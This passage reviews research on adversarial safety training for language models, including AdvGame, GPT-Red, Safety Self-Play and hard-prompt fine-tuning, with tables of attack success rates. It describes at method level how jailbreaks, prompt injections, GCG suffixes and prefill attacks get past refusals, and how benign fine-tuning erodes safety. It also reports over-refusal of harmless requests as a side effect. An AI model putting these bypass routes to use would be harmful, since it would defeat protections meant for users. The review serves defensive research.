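*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGame, a method developed at Meta that is closer to iterative preference training. It trains separate attacker and defender models, both with DPO on fresh samples. For each of the attacker's prompts, the defender writes two answers, and a judge chooses the better one. For harmful requests, the judge prefers answers that steer towards safe information. The samples come from a moving average of each model's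 recent versions, which makes training more stable.

Paulus and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time. The table shows attack success rates for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker that doesn't improve | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge that scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
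| Samples from the current model only | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

In this experiment, raising the difficulty by training the attacker halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak. However, most of the improvement, 53 of 61 percentage points, also occurred when the attacker did not improve. Comparing answers side by side and sampling from the moving average both mattered more than rising difficulty.

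The protection also depended on the type of attack. Paulus and colleagues trained only on attacks in readable language. Two automated methods that search for such attacks succeeded 7% and 10% of the time against the Qwen defender, while the suffix attack GCG, whose text is mostly unreadable, succeeded 25%. The Llama 3.1 8B defender improved only slightly on DAN, where the attack success rate fell from 49.3% to 42.0%. It also became much more cautious, complying with only 69.9% of the harmless look-alike prompts in WildJailbreak, down from 98.8%.

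Paulus and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4o as the judge and found that DAN attacks succeeded 36.3% of the time, the same rate as for the original model. Liu and colleagues, who used a different judging method, had reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%. Whether a fix appears to have carried over can therefore depend on the choice of judge.

### GPT-Red and its population of defenders

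OpenAI ran the largest published experiment of this kind, described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained an attacker mainly to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The defender earns its reward by ignoring the planted instructions and finishing the user's task, so it can't earn the reward by refusing to work.

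In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different strengths, so that no single method would work against all of them. The final training run used OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5 as opponents and took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model.

In a smaller controlled experiment, a separate defender trained against each of three kinds of attacker: a frozen model, a frozen model that could test its attacks on the defender and revise them, and an attacker that learned during training. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests. This agrees with the Self-RedTeam and AdvGame comparisons.

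OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6, its latest model at the time. Wallace and colleagues ranked the attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area of use, and all tasks in one area, agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out group, and 89% in the best case. In a new search for weaknesses, using scenarios from a 2025 competition, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded.

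These results are good evidence that resistance can spread from weaker attacks to stronger ones. They don't show whether training on the stronger half would have worked better, because no version of GPT-5.6 was trained on it. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of one class of difficult attacks, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, but the two models differ in many other ways.

Most of the held-out attacks also came from GPT-Red. The main exception was a set that people wrote for the 2025 competition. With one grading error corrected, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, but they had not been adapted to GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved", and that GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and requests for prohibited content.

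### Replaying earlier failures

A learning attacker may abandon a weakness before the defender has fully corrected it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, address this with a method called Safety Self-Play, which stores prompts that the defender handled badly and trains on them again. Each stored prompt i has a priority:

$$\text{priority}_i = (1 - \bar r_i) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i + 1}}$$

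Here r̄ᵢ is the defender's latest reward on the prompt (from 0 to 1), nᵢ is the number of times the model has replayed it, N is the number of stored prompts, and c is a constant. The first term favours prompts that the defender still handles badly, and the second favours prompts that it has rarely revisited.

The table shows attack success rates averaged over six attack methods.

| Model | Full method | Replay without the priority rule | No replay |
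|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.1% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| Mistral 8B | 5.3% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 6.5% | 8.4% | 9.4% |

Removing replay raised the success rate of every attack method on every model, though only by 1 to 3 points on average. Replay also adds examples to each training batch, so a fairer comparison would replace them with an equal number of new prompts.

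Safety Self-Play removes a stored prompt once the defender handles it well enough. This keeps training focused on current weaknesses, but the model stops training on the prompts it has solved. If it later fails on one of them again, that prompt returns to training only when the attacker happens to produce it again. A store that kept a few solved prompts would be closer to a curriculum as Bengio and colleagues define it.

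Repeated rounds against an improving attacker can also bring diminishing returns. In *MTSA* by Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model called Zephyr went through three rounds of preference-style training on conversations in which the attacker works over several turns. The researchers tested each version with two attack methods that they had not used in training:

| Attack method | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
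|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 43.5% | 24.5% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| RedQueen | 57.5% | 31.0% | 24.5% | 19.5% |

The first round produced more than 60% of the total reduction in both cases. This may be partly because Guo and colleagues used a safety prompt to rewrite harmful replies in that round, while in later rounds the model had to produce its own safe answers. The improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks, but they did not run three rounds against an attacker of constant strength, so they can't say how much the rising difficulty contributed.

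### Breadth or difficulty?

An attacker that keeps learning makes the training prompts both harder and more varied, so separating the two effects requires holding one constant. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) come closest to doing this in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 disguised harmful requests and kept the requests that produced both harmful and harmless answers, about 2,400 for each of two Llama models. They trained one copy of each model on the hardest half of these requests and another on a random half. Both copies were trained to imitate the original model's harmless answers, and both also trained on the same set of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

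The last column estimates how well each model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, using d′, a standard measure from the study of perception. Here it is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \text{attack success rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{refusal rate on harmless requests})$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A model that simply refuses more of everything changes both terms, and d′ stays about the same.

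| Model | Training prompts | Attack success | Harmless look-alikes refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 2.0 |
| | Random half | 7.9% | 30.0% | 1.9 |
| | Hardest half | 5.1% | 49.0% | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 20.1% | 14.3% | 1.9 |
| | Random half | 6.8% | 52.4% | 1.4 |
| | Hardest half | 3.4% | 66.2% | 1.4 |

Training on harder prompts prevented about 3 more attacks per hundred but made the models refuse 14 to 19 more harmless requests per hundred. By the d′ estimate, neither kind of training made the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and they mostly just became more likely to refuse. The estimate is rough because it counts every harmless answer to a harmful request as a refusal. Over-refusal was much worse without the harmless look-alikes in training, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the hardest half refused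 84% of them.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the random half taught finer distinctions because it was broader. That is plausible, but they held constant only the number of prompts and the target answers, so the hardest prompts may also have covered fewer subjects or kinds of disguise. The researchers ran each version once, on a single model family.

The choice of safety data also affects which failures remain. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how vulnerable models were to each of about 3,200 prompts. On WildJailbreak prompts, the vulnerabilities of two models trained with the same recipe had a correlation of 0.85, but changing the data used for supervised safety training produced a model whose correlation with the original was only 0.39. But on human-written jailbreaks, changing the data made little difference, with correlations of 0.77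 and 0.82.

More diverse training data doesn't always help either. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) trained guard models on more and less diverse safety data. The more diverse data reliably improved detection of some unfamiliar failures, such as scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims. For other failures, it had little effect or made detection worse. Guard models only classify text, so the results might differ for models that have to answer requests.

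A clean test would compare four training sets of equal size, one for each combination of few or many kinds of disguise and low or high success rates. None of the studies of self-play and hard prompts discussed here includes such a test.

### What an average can hide

Narrow coverage is easy to miss when researchers report only an average. On a test with ten equally large categories of harm, a model that gives harmful answers to 6% of requests in every category has the same average as one that gives them to 1% of requests in nine categories and 51% in the tenth.

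Real models show wide gaps in safety between categories. *aiXamine* (2026) found that the average gap between a model's best and worst categories within the same test was 16.8 percentage points for general safety and 47 points for jailbreak resistance. Staged-Competence reduced harmful answers by similar proportions in rare and common categories, but other methods may not.

Safety training can make a model easier to attack in some categories. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computing an attacker needs to get harmful answers from Qwen3-4B, with and without safety reinforcement learning. After the training, attacks involving harassment or misinformation needed much more computing. But for cybercrime, illegal activities, and chemical and biological weapons or drugs, an attacker got more harmful output per unit of computing from the safety-trained model than from the original.

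Cat-DPO, a method by Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026), responds to this problem by giving each category of harm its own margin, which tightens while the model still gives unsafe answers in that category and relaxes as it improves. The usual way to add a margin m to DPO is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta - m)$$

which changes a pair's weight from 1 − σ(βΔ) to 1 − σ(βΔ − m). A pair with a scaled gap βΔ of 2 has a weight of 0.12 without a margin and 0.50 with a margin of 2. Training can thus keep working on a weak category after the model has begun to rank its pairs correctly, without putting the same pressure on categories it has already mastered.

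Yang and colleagues tested Cat-DPO on two models against six other preference methods and found that it improved average safety and helpfulness and narrowed the gap between the best and worst categories. The result supports matching difficulty to the model's ability separately for each kind of harm. The categories must be defined before training, however, so a failure outside them gets no margin of its own.

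### Safety in the first few tokens

A model can pass all these tests and still have a fix that is easy to undo. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training often acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. Modest fine-tuning can weaken the opening refusal, and an attacker can sometimes get past it. In either case, the model may then continue much as it would have before safety training.

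A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let q be the probability that the model opens with a refusal, and h the probability that it gives a harmful answer if it doesn't. The rate of harmful answers is then

$$(1 - q)\,h$$

Suppose two models both open with a refusal 99% of the time (q = 99%) but differ in h. Later fine-tuning lowers q to 70% and leaves h unchanged. A prefill attack sets q to zero because it writes the opening for the model.

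| Model | h | Right after safety training | After later fine-tuning | Under a prefill attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow fix | 90% | 0.9% | 27% | 90% |
| Deeper fix | 20% | 0.2% | 6% | 20% |

Both models would appear almost perfectly safe in an ordinary test. The prefill attack reveals the difference, so Staged-Competence's lower prefill success rates are encouraging. The 2024 study proposes a fine-tuning loss that keeps q high by protecting the probabilities of the early tokens. Deeper training is meant to lower h.

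Later work tries to explain why models continue a harmful answer once they have started it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signs that a model recognises harm grow stronger as the answer goes on. The researchers could read these signs clearly only after inserting a marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, so the model may represent the harm without acting on it. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to models refusing without reasoning about why a request is harmful, which leaves them vulnerable when the wording changes.

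Two studies attribute part of the problem to DPO and propose remedies that don't involve harder data. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* argues that DPO's loss is poorly suited to learning refusals. Its replacement targets h directly by training the model to refuse even after producing part of an unsafe answer, and also tries to remove harmful knowledge. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute overfitting in safety training to an imbalance in how well the model understands the chosen and rejected answers. Their method adjusts how strongly training acts on each.

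A model can also learn to refuse while harmful knowledge remains accessible inside it. *DANGERLENS* (2026) examined models of three sizes, including some that had previously trained on harmful material. After identical safety training, harmful concepts were on average more accessible inside the models with that earlier training, even though they refused. This doesn't prove that a model will misuse those concepts, but it is one reason later training might bring the harmful behaviour back.

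### Easier cases and further fine-tuning

The evidence so far suggests that training on ever harder attacks does not make models forget how to handle plainly worded harmful requests. Across five models, Self-RedTeam improved every measure of this except Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on StrongREJECT, which fell from 97.1% to 95.8%. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, models trained on the hardest half gave harmful answers to almost none of the clearly harmful requests in the ClearHarm test.

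Among the easy cases, performance worsened on the harmless ones. Even when the data included look-alikes, training on the hardest half of the prompts raised refusals of ordinary harmless prompts from 4.5% to 14.3% on the larger Llama model and from 5.1% to 19.0% on the smaller one. Training on a random half had a similar effect, so the cause was probably adversarial training in general rather than the difficulty of the prompts.

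All these tests took place right after safety training. A control experiment by Gupta and colleagues gives some idea of what later training could do. They fine-tuned the original Llama models on ordinary harmless prompts, using the models' own answers as targets. The table shows how often attacks then succeeded.

| Model | Test | Before | About 1,200 examples | About 2,400 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
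| Llama 3 8B | ClearHarm | 1.1% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | WildJailbreak | 11.5% | 12.8% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ClearHarm | 8.0% | 10.6% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | WildJailbreak | 20.1% | 11.8% | 15.7% |

Fine-tuning made both models less safe on clearly harmful requests, although the data contained no harmful examples and taught the models nothing new. The smaller model became safer on the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, so a developer who used only that test would have missed the model's decline in safety on clearly harmful requests.

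Gupta and colleagues did not give this harmless training to the models they had made safer. The main results of Self-RedTeam, AdvGame, GPT-Red, Safety Self-Play and MTSA don't include such a test either. These studies therefore don't show whether a fix learned from hard or escalating prompts lasts longer than one learned from easy or random prompts. Researchers could use Plaut's measure of persistence to make that comparison.

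Whether the fixes reach new failures and survive later training could change which schedule looks best. Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time against a model without safety training. One schedule lowers the rate to 3%, but half of that reduction is lost after further fine-tuning. Another lowers it to 6%, and 80% of the reduction remains. The first model would end at 11.5% and the second at 8.8%.
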